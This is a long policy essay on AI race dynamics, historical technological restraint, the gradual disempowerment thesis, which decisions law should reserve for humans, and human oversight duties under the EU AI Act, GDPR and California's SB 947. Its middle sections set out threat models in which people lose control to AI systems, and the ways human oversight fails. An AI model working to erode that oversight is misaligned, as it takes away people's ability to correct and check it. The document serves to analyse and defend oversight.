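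Reliable enforcement is a strong assumption. If the regulator catches racing with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*, the expected penalty is *p* × *F*. Racing gains a developer 1 in either column of the first table, so the expected penalty must exceed 1 to deter a developer that cares about average results. A penalty of 2 works only if the regulator catches more than half of all violations. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must exceed 10. The regulator also needs a definition of racing that an inspector can check. A very large training run uses a lot of electricity and hardware, but a decision to skip two weeks of safety testing may leave almost no trace outside the company.

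The penalty must also be large compared with the prize. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the expected penalty would have to exceed 7 to deter a developer whose rival slows. A fine that arrives years later may not deter a company that expects to have won by then, so the enforcement delays described in the previous section contribute to the competition problem.

National borders create the most serious difficulty. If the regulator can penalise A but not B, A slows and gets 1, while B races and gets 4. A would have got 2 in an unregulated race, so its own government has left it worse off. This is the best argument against acting alone. It is much weaker when B wants to sell in A's country, since a government can set conditions for everyone who enters its market, as the EU AI Act does. A foreign military laboratory, however, doesn't need customers abroad. In ThePrint's *AI dominance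 is not inevitable. The argument is both misleading and exaggerated*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits rejects inevitability but accepts that the argument for keeping up has "real purchase" in national security. He adds that it distracts from agreements with adversaries to limit military AI.

Developers that compete repeatedly may be able to restrain each other. Suppose each slows until the other races, then races permanently. Racing first gains a developer 1 unit of benefit now, but it loses 1 unit in every later round. Slowing is then worthwhile if the developer values each round at least half as much as the one before it. The arrangement collapses if one victory ends the competition. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates this pressure to be first, so the belief increases the value of winning.

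The payoff of 4 for racing alone is also open to dispute. The essay *On Inevitability* argues that the United States and China can cooperate on superintelligent AI because neither gains by destroying itself. If a lone racer gets only 2.5 because its own system might harm it, each side does best to slow when its rival slows and to race when its rival races. Each should slow if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Inspections that let each side see what the other is doing could then be enough to get both to slow, even without a penalty. How governments should regulate the race therefore depends partly on whether their leaders see a lead in AI as an advantage or as a danger to themselves.

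The model leaves out everyone except the developers. Two companies could both be content to race while the public bears most of the risk. Some developers and investors would also reject the payoff of 3 that the model assigns to mutual slowing. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), the investor Marc Andreessen represents the view that society should unleash AI and that regulation stands in the way of progress, which leaves no dilemma to solve. *Slowing AI development to give institutions time* covers the pauses AI companies have made and the talks between the United States and China.

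### Four cases of restraint

Historical examples can disprove the claim that societies never hold back a promising technology, but they can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has a full list of the technologies that people considered and abandoned. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, makes the related point that the paths societies did not take tend to disappear from the record, so the present looks like the only possible result.

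**Human reproductive cloning.** In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned cloning to produce a child, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. There is still no confirmed birth of a human clone. Technical difficulty explains part of this, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. But Chinese scientists reported cloned monkeys in 2018, and no recognised clinic has since offered cloned children.

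Restraint was fairly easy here because most people found the idea repellent, it promised little money and no military advantage, and it required skilled staff who could lose their licences. General-purpose AI has almost none of these features. Some uses of AI may have them, so a narrow ban is more likely to succeed than a general one. Even then, one determined person can break a strong norm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had genetically edited, despite broad scientific opposition. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, but the edits were irreversible.

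In 1974 a group of leading biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, which combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

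The pause in recombinant DNA research before the 1975 Asilomar conference lasted less than a year and only delayed the work. It succeeded because the field was small, its leaders agreed and most American laboratories depended on public grants that the government could withdraw. The guidelines that followed did not bind private companies, but the industry had barely begun. AI researchers have also issued warnings, including the open letter of March 2023, but many of them work for companies that have invested huge sums and don't need public grants. A government that wants similar restraint in AI would need other leverage, such as control over computing power or access to public contracts.

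In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, although supporters warned that Europe and the Soviet Union would take the market. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over American land. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde. Only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003, so the United States lost very little by staying out of the race.

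The US supersonic airliner project needed public money and had poor economics, and everyone under a flight path could hear the sonic boom. AI companies have private capital and many paying customers, and an unfair automated decision may be invisible even to the person it affects. Data centres are the closest parallel, since they need land, electricity and permits, and neighbours notice them. Restraint can also be temporary. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban on supersonic flights over land.

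**Nuclear weapons.** This case began with a failure of restraint. *Technology and Society* recounts how Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939 warned about German progress and led to the American bomb project. Germany never made a sustained attempt to build a bomb, so the United States was racing a rival that had barely started. A government that hears that another country is about to win the AI race should therefore ask for evidence of what that country is building.

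Later efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly succeeded. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. Treaties, security guarantees and fear of retaliation all helped. It also helped that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and which inspectors can measure.

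AI has a partial equivalent in the advanced chips that companies need to train the largest models. As Dally argued at the Senate hearings, anyone can send AI software around the world at the press of a button, but the chips his own company sells have to be shipped. Control is much weaker after training, because anyone who obtains the finished model's file can copy it. Inspectors can also infer less from finding chips, because hospitals, banks and armies use the same ones. The nuclear precedent therefore gives some support to controls on training, but very little reason to hope that a model can be recalled once it has spread.

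### Whether adoption can be reversed

AI's spread does not prove that it is permanent. Eisikovits compares AI with smartphones, which Americans had come to regard as a fact of life. After evidence emerged that phones and social media were harming teenagers' mental health, school districts across the United States began to ban phones. The bans show that institutions can withdraw a popular technology from a particular setting, but not that society can give it up, since the same pupils still use their phones at home.

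Ending one use of a technology is often enough to protect human agency. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that flagged people for suspected welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The Netherlands could end that practice without giving up computers. Whether an office can stop using a system depends on practical matters, such as whether its staff still know how to do the work, who holds the records and when the contract ends. Rule drafters can check these before the office buys the system.

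Public opinion has not moved steadily towards acceptance either. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares survey answers from before and after generative AI became popular. The share of responses that called a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from about 24% to 30%. Acceptance was lowest for decisions with serious effects on people, such as releasing prisoners, stopping a therapy and hiring. People may disapprove of such uses while using chatbots themselves, so the result is weak evidence about whether overall adoption will fall. But it suggests that a law restricting high-stakes uses could find public support.

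Some people also adopt AI because institutions require it. The Convivial Society calls this "manufactured inevitability" and mentions Ohio State University, which mandated AI use as part of a teaching initiative, and Purdue University, which made AI competency a graduation requirement. A university may have good reasons for such a policy, but identifiable people chose it and can revise it.

### Responsibility and self-fulfilling belief

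The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected to the idea of inevitability on moral grounds in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage quoted by The Convivial Society, he called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because it removes responsibility from everyone who believes it, when "in fact there are actors."

A developer might reply that its own restraint would achieve nothing, since a competitor would build the same system. In the race game, this is a reason to seek a common rule, but it is a poor excuse for everything else the developer does. A company that can't stop the race still chooses how to test its product, whom to sell it to and whether to lobby against the rule that would restrain its rivals. However, Weizenbaum's charge doesn't show that inevitability is false, because a belief can be correct even if it is convenient for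 the people who hold it.

MIT Technology Review adds that the belief can fulfil itself, because nobody tries to change a trend that everyone thinks is inescapable. In the game, this can happen when a lone racer gets 2.5. A developer that is certain its rival will race then does best to race too, so pessimism on both sides produces the race that both expected. When a lone racer gets 4, racing is best whatever a developer believes about its rival, so optimism alone doesn't help.

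Nobody appears to have measured this effect directly. Leach shows that senators repeated the industry's view. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." But her study has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the testimony changed his mind or he had made a realistic judgment about Congress. Oldenburg and Papyshev similarly argue from three texts that stories of a fixed future narrow the choice of policies. One of the texts, from the Distributed AI Research Institute, explicitly treats refusing to build a harmful system as an option, which doesn't fit their general claim very well.

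Experiments have tested related messages, with mixed results:

- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed some of 2,142 Americans positive messages about AI's environmental effects. The messages lowered support for regulation.
- In a survey of 2,440 US adults reported by UC Merced, Menon and Zhang found that reading about rapid AI progress left policy preferences essentially unchanged.
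- In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI became more likely to support a complete stop to its development and use. Even without that information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported one.

Information about AI can therefore change support for regulation, but none of these experiments told people that AI was unstoppable. A direct test would give two randomly assigned groups the same facts, tell only one group that nobody can alter the outcome, and then compare what they do, such as whether they write to a representative. This would measure the effect only on citizens, but the theory also concerns investors, executives and ministers. The self-fulfilling effect is plausible, but its size will remain unknown until someone runs such tests.

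### The structural argument against democratic control

A deeper form of pessimism holds that people do make the choices about AI, but that democratic institutions cannot control those choices. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, begins with what he calls venture legalism, in which companies use the law, or gaps in it, to profit from AI before anyone can hold them responsible. His example is collecting text and images from the internet to train models. The companies consider this legal and the copyright holders do not, but both accept that the law applies.

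Veitch thinks the law can't apply to autonomous AI at all, because an AI agent is not a legal person, has no intentions that a court could judge and doesn't fear punishment. He calls this a-legality, meaning that the law can't classify the agent's conduct as legal or illegal. Authoritarian states face the same problem, since they can't imprison software or rely on its loyalty.

Veitch's case against democracy predates AI. Modern constitutions give citizens equal votes but protect private property from much of what voters might decide. Great inequality of wealth and influence can therefore exist alongside free elections. Veitch sees this as the system working as designed, so he considers it delusional to expect democracy to restrain the wealthiest technology companies. Governments are also customers of those companies, and the EU excluded military and national security uses from the AI Act.

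Veitch anticipates the objection that law has changed before. For example, English law gave husbands immunity for raping their wives until the courts ended it in the 1990s. He answers that a comparable change for AI would mean discarding property, individual rights and legal personality, which are the foundations of a market economy.

The law regulates horses through their owners, by making them pay for damage and deciding where they may keep the animals. In the same way, it can regulate the companies that train AI agents, the businesses that use them and the data centres that run them, without treating the agent as a person. Veitch's strongest counterexample is an agent that runs on a decentralised network and pays its own costs, with no obvious owner. Even that agent needs computers and electricity that someone supplies, though finding the supplier could be slow. The counterexample is a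 good reason to regulate such systems before they become common, but it doesn't apply to an AI system that a bank or ministry buys from a known company.

Veitch's claim about property is also too strong. Unequal market societies have restricted what owners may do with factories, medicines, aircraft and nuclear material, and they still have property and companies. Requiring that a person decide a welfare application demands less of a company than many of those laws did. Democracies also cleaned up car exhaust, so his argument can't prove that they are unable to restrain powerful businesses at all.

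But Veitch's account of political power helps explain why control so often falls short. The EU's 16-month postponement of the high-risk duties is the kind of event he would expect. An article in Transforming Society presents a less fatalistic version of this worry. It warns of a clear risk that the AI Act will leave the most problematic aspects of AI in place, even if the technology companies' lobbying against it fails, and notes that global competition is pushing the EU to build more AI infrastructure. It still rejects the idea that AI's unfettered spread is inevitable, and raises the possibility of direct action. Veitch himself calls for new institutions, which would make little sense if nothing could be done. His argument would be much more convincing if governments passed rules that imposed real costs on the largest AI companies, funded the regulators properly, and still repeatedly failed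 to enforce the rules.

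## Choosing which decisions must stay with people

If governments can still steer AI, they have to choose which decisions people will keep making. They can miss the combined effect if they judge each proposed delegation separately. Suppose a tax authority automates its reminder letters, then the choice of whom to audit, then the first answer to an appeal, and finally the advice it gives ministers on new tax rules. Each step saves money, and few people object. By the end, no official can explain why the authority treats one group of taxpayers more harshly than another, even though nobody decided to give up that understanding.

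### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tries to seize power and every system does what its operator asked.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that institutions serve people partly because of elections, strikes and boycotts, but more because institutions need people. Companies need employees and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. States need workers to tax and citizens who mostly obey the law without coercion. Even a dictatorship needs human security forces, who may refuse an order. On 9 October 1989, East German forces in Leipzig had prepared to break up a protest, but they let some 70,000 people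 march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AI may eventually compete with people at nearly all cognitive work. If wages disappear, households have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The paper compares this with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Culture also loses a safeguard, because an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them. AI systems could go on spreading it without any followers.

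Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three systems can do harm as well as provide restraint, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. A restraint can also create a new weakness. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Each step depends on a premise that could be false.

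| Step | Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Law, elections and moral beliefs would not protect people well enough alone | Institutions go on serving people whose work and taxes they don't need |
| AI removes the need | AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly all work | A large share of jobs stays with people even as AI improves |
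| Losses in one system spread to the others | Those who gain from automation can buy influence faster than others can resist | Governments tax or restrict the largest AI companies against their will |
| The loss becomes permanent | People notice too late or fail to act together | Institutions take back important functions from AI |

Some evidence already counts against the first premise. Welfare states support severely disabled people who will never pay taxes, which suggests that moral beliefs and law have some influence of their own. Norway is a partial exception to the pattern of rentier states because it became rich from oil and stayed democratic, but it had built its democratic institutions before it found the oil. If AI produces a similar windfall, countries that already have strong institutions may do much better than those that try to build them later.

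### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes whose author describes them as rough. It accepts that wages may vanish but points out that somebody will still own the machines. By default the owners will be human, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn, so the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people. It guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though AI reliably does what people want are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

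In online replies, the paper's authors answer that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on dividends cannot, so property becomes more important just as its owners lose their other sources of leverage. They also argue that formal control can become empty, as when British officials collect taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say over them. The example supports the claim that title and control can separate. But the English crown lost much of its power through civil war and revolution, so the example gives little support to the idea that nobody would notice.

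The critic also doubts that the few dozen people who run the most powerful governments and AI companies would let competition take away their control, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. The authors reply that such leaders already serve their institutions as much as they direct them, and that an organisation that pauses to consult people may lose to one that doesn't. This is a version of the race game in the previous section, so a common rule could change the outcome. The critic has the better argument about what would happen to the few people at the top, who have both the motive and the means to protect themselves.

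For most citizens, however, the dispute changes little, because they lose their say whether power passes to machines or to a few hundred people. It matters more for writing laws. A law requiring "a human decision" would allow one president to command an army of machines, since a human gave the order. To guard against concentration of power, a law has to keep many people involved, including some who can refuse orders.

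Another objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand the danger better once it is visible and will have AI to help them. This has the same weakness as Rinehart's case for waiting. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people will meanwhile lose the effective votes, bargaining power and skill they would need to respond. A government that decides to wait should at least protect these.

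*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different premise, that AI progress will continue without interruption while human influence declines. The objection is serious because the predicted upheaval could itself interrupt progress. If households lost their income, for example, companies would have fewer customers to pay for the next generation of AI. But an interruption might come too late to restore what people had lost, so the objection makes the full scenario less certain but doesn't rule out its early stages.

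Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and because countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. Regulators therefore have good reason to reserve only a few decisions for people and to choose them well. A law that required a person to approve every automated action would be expensive, and companies would soon find ways around it.

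### Criteria for reserving a decision

Reserved decisions are those that a rule requires a person to make. Five criteria help identify them, and each calls for a different kind of human involvement.

The first consideration is how a decision affects people's rights. A decision that can take away someone's liberty, livelihood, home or life deserves more protection than one about which advertisement to show. A decision's formal subject can be a misleading guide to its effect, because a delayed payment of €200 may be trivial for one family and lead to eviction for another.

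Reversibility affects when a person has to step in. If an authority can fully undo a mistake, a machine can decide at once and a person can review the result on request. If it can't, a person has to decide before anything happens. A decision may be legally reversible and still cause a permanent loss, as when a court compensates a worker who has since lost her home.

Some decisions need democratic legitimacy because they set priorities for everyone or use force in the public's name. Data alone cannot determine how much unemployment a country should accept to lower inflation. Voters, or representatives they can remove, must be able to change such a choice, so it is not enough for an official to sign off on it.

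Someone may also need to answer for a decision, by giving reasons and accepting the consequences if it was wrong. An organisation can sometimes do this without a human decision-maker. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger, Jake Moffatt, because its chatbot had misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had denied responsibility for what the chatbot told him. Money was an adequate remedy in that case. Where the wrong could be a crime, such as an unlawful killing, there must be a person a court can try.

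Finally, people may need to keep making a decision to stay good at it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But if relying on AI did weaken the doctors' skills, a hospital that counts on them as a backup is gradually losing that backup. The remedy is to have people handle a regular share of cases unaided, which takes much less work than having them handle every case.

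### Dismissal, refunds and lethal force

| Criterion | Dismissing a worker | Approving a routine refund | Authorising lethal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on rights | Serious | Small | The most serious possible |
| Reversibility | Partial | Nearly complete | None |
| Democratic legitimacy | Needed for the general rules, not for each case | Not needed | Needed, because the state is using force for the public |
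| Someone to answer for it | A manager who can give reasons | The company | An identifiable commander |
| Need for practice | Moderate | Low | High |
| Suitable rule | A person decides before the dismissal takes effect | AI decides, and a person reviews refusals on request | A person authorises the use of force, within narrow limits |

A person should decide whether to dismiss a worker, and that person needs the authority to reject the software's recommendation and enough knowledge of the job to recognise when the data are misleading. For example, if a warehouse system recommends firing a picker whose speed has fallen by 30%, her manager may know that she has been training two new colleagues. The rule also has to cover decisions that amount to dismissal. If software cuts a worker's hours from 40 to 4 a week, she will probably leave, and a rule limited to formal termination would not protect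 her.

Having people approve every refund would mostly waste a shop's money. If the shop receives a million requests a year and each takes ten minutes to review, it would need about 167,000 hours of work, or roughly 100 full-time employees. Customers who get their money back rarely need a person to confirm the decision, so staff could review only the refusals. If the AI grants 95% of requests, five employees are enough.

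The same design would be risky in a welfare office. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay benefits. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. Each demand looked like routine accounting, but the amounts mattered greatly to people on low incomes, and the same error affected all of them. A drafter should judge a decision by its worst plausible effect and the number of people it affects, not by the average case.

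Lethal force meets all five criteria, but a rule that a person must "authorise" it doesn't specify how much that person must decide. A commander might approve one attack on one identified target, or approve attacks on every vehicle of a certain type within 50 kilometres for the next month. In the second case, the machine makes most of the decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of their use.

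Ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles are the strongest exception. The crew may have only seconds to react, and destroying a missile need not kill anyone. A person can decide in advance when and where such a system may operate. This exception would not justify letting a machine choose people to kill, even though the two systems may use similar software.

The gradual disempowerment argument adds another reason to keep decisions about lethal force with people. The soldiers in Leipzig could protect the public because the state needed them. A government with autonomous weapons would not need soldiers' cooperation, so a rule on weapons used abroad also affects how safely citizens can protest at home.

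### Three legal forms

A legislature can keep a decision with people by banning an AI practice, giving people a right to human review, or banning decisions that AI makes alone.

| Legal form | Example | When a person takes part | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Never, because the practice is unlawful even with human approval | Narrow definitions |
| Right to human review | Article 22 of the GDPR | After the decision, if the affected person asks | Covers only decisions based solely on automated processing |
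| Ban on decisions by AI alone | California's SB 947 | Before the employer acts | Covers only discipline and dismissal |

A ban makes sense for practices that human review could not make acceptable. The AI Act, for example, prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

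*Article 22 of the GDPR.* The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or similarly significant effects on them. Although the text describes a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

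- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The article does not list these minimum rights for decisions that a law authorises, so the safeguards depend on that law. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

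Much therefore depends on what counts as a fully automated decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This closed the loophole of having the agency calculate the score and a bank employee merely sign off on it. In the same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber drivers who had lost access to their accounts and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, but the drivers had to go to court to establish this. A right that people must claim works poorly for those who don't know that AI decided their case or can't afford to object.

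California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which restricts the use of automated decision systems to discipline or dismiss employees, on 30 September 2026. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, had described it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on such a system for these decisions. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if the person can't do so or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

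The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on such a system and that a person reviewed the result. The employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used. In legal proceedings over the ban or the corroboration rule, once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied. This provision is valuable because the employer usually holds the evidence.

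The statute's weaknesses are mostly in the details. It defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". A reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, so a manager could confirm a low productivity score by reading the scanner records behind it, without asking why the worker was slow. The next section covers whether such reviewers catch errors. The employee gets the notice together with the decision. The statute gives her a person to contact but no right to have the dismissal reconsidered, a point on which Article 22 is stronger.

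The exceptions are narrower than in the GDPR. The law has no exception for an individual's consent, which makes sense because a worker who needs a job can hardly refuse. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement, but the waiver must be explicit and the agreement must provide its own protection from algorithmic management. The law also exempts systems that a federal statute, regulation or binding contract makes necessary for developing certain aircraft or for national security, military, space or defence products.

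Enforcement may be the largest problem. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a careful review costs an employer $200 and the state catches one violation in ten. The expected penalty would be $50, so skipping the review would save money. Court actions can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which would make skipping reviews more expensive than doing them if officials bring enough cases. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a worker's express right to sue for damages and a right to a copy of the past 12 months of data. They also dropped references to "deactivation", the usual way platforms dismiss drivers, so the law may not help many app workers whom platforms treat as contractors.

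These cuts may have been necessary to pass any law at all. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion, objecting, according to HR Dive, that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even innocuous tools. The new law will apply from 1 July 2027, about 28 months after McNerney introduced the earlier bill in March 2025. That is much faster than the 80 months for the AI Act's main high-risk duties, although California's law covers far less. This suggests that a legislature can protect one well-defined decision fairly quickly if it leaves the others for later.

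### The case for delegating

All these rules are justified only if people make better decisions than machines, or at least if involving people is worth the drawbacks. Research on prediction gives reason to doubt that people decide better. Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared professionals' judgments with statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in a third to almost half of the studies, while the professionals were substantially better in at most 16%.

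Bail decisions are a harder test because a person's liberty depends on them. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate an algorithm choosing which defendants to release before trial. They estimated that it could have reduced failures, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures. For defendants whom a judge jailed but the algorithm would have released, insisting on human judgment looks like a poor way to protect human agency.

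These results are strong evidence for using algorithms to predict measurable outcomes. A bail decision also requires a judgment about how much risk justifies jailing a person who is legally innocent, and that judgment belongs to legislators and judges. They can make it openly by setting the threshold at which the algorithm recommends detention. The algorithm would then apply their policy, and a judge could still depart from it for stated reasons. For many decisions, this preserves more human agency than leaving each judge to follow an unstated threshold of her own.

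Refusing to delegate has drawbacks even when the machine is no more accurate, because people are slower. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 947* (2026), acknowledged that automated systems can find patterns in huge datasets and decide far faster and at far greater scale than people can, though it also warned of hazards in life-changing decisions. If a benefits office takes four months to approve a claim that software could approve in a minute, the applicant spends those months in poverty. As with refunds, an office can often avoid this delay by letting the machine approve claims while people decide refusals.

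Some people would reserve certain decisions for humans even if a machine made fewer mistakes. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching from Francis's successor, describes its subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers' right to a just wage and condemned employers who treated people as mere instruments for making money.

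Catholic teaching on labour applies to AI, as does its teaching on war. In the case of dismissal, the teaching on labour supports leaving the decision to someone who can see the worker as more than a productivity score. That argument rests on dignity, so it holds however accurate the software becomes. But it is hard to apply when dignity and safety conflict. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers did, those who insisted on a human decision would have to justify the additional deaths. So far that comparison is hypothetical, and the burden of proof should fall on those who want to deploy the weapon, since its errors are irreversible.

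One objection to reserving decisions for people is that delegating can itself be an exercise of agency. People hire lawyers, follow doctors' advice and let fund managers invest their pensions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that refusing to hand control to well-designed AI could be a grave mistake because people are often selfish and incompetent. It compares human decision-makers in a world with such AI to a ten-year-old in charge of big decisions.

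In the online discussion, Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI would serve. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has moved towards a dictatorship. The AI's competence doesn't solve either problem. The comparison with a child also assumes somebody has already established that the AI is wiser and on our side, and people need to keep enough understanding and authority to check that.

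Delegation expresses a person's agency when she knows what she is handing over, can take it back, and is mainly deciding about her own affairs. Someone who lets software manage her savings meets these conditions if she can close the account. An employer that lets software fire people does not, because it exercises its own agency by reducing theirs. A public can also delegate, as when a city council votes to let AI set bus timetables for three years. The council can take the power back only if the city still employs people who can plan a timetable, so the council should also fund the work of keeping them in practice.

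## Designing human oversight that changes outcomes

Reserving a decision for a person achieves little if that person approves whatever the software recommends. California's SB 947 can require an employer to have someone corroborate the software's output before dismissing a worker, but it can't ensure that person notices when the output is wrong. The EU AI Act describes human oversight in more detail, so it shows fairly well what legislation can secure and what depends on the organisations that use AI.

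### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys software to screen job applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The main duties for both will apply from December 2027.

Article 14 covers what the provider must build. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider has to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. "As appropriate and proportionate", the design must enable the overseer to:

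- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure.

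A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. Those are among the uses where a false match can harm a person most.

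The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

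The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. It sets no minimum time per case, no maximum caseload and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch. An authority could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but it would have to decide for itself how much is enough.

| Duty | What an inspector can easily check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
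| Help the overseer understand the system | The manual and training material | Whether she understands it |
| Provide override and stop functions | Whether the functions work | Whether she uses them in the right cases |
| Choose competent, trained people | Qualifications and course records | Whether they catch errors |
| Give them authority and support | Job descriptions | Whether overriding harms their careers, and how long they have per case |
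| Monitor the system | The logs | Whether anyone reads them |

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not just be present. He cites draft European Commission guidelines, under which adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't overturn its output. But inspectors mostly see procedures, which Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers a poor proxy for the ability to override.

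Some deployers will also lack the information they need. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for the makers of recruitment software. In their example, a firm builds a system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. The firm is legally responsible for the system but depends on the model's developer for technical details. If the developer withholds them, the firm can't pass them on to the recruiters. The example is simplified, and they didn't measure how often this happens.

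The design of the recruitment process can limit oversight too. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist can reject an unsuitable applicant, but she can't rescue a good one whom the software left out. To make her override useful, the provider has to show her some of the applications the software rejected.

### How overrides change the number of errors

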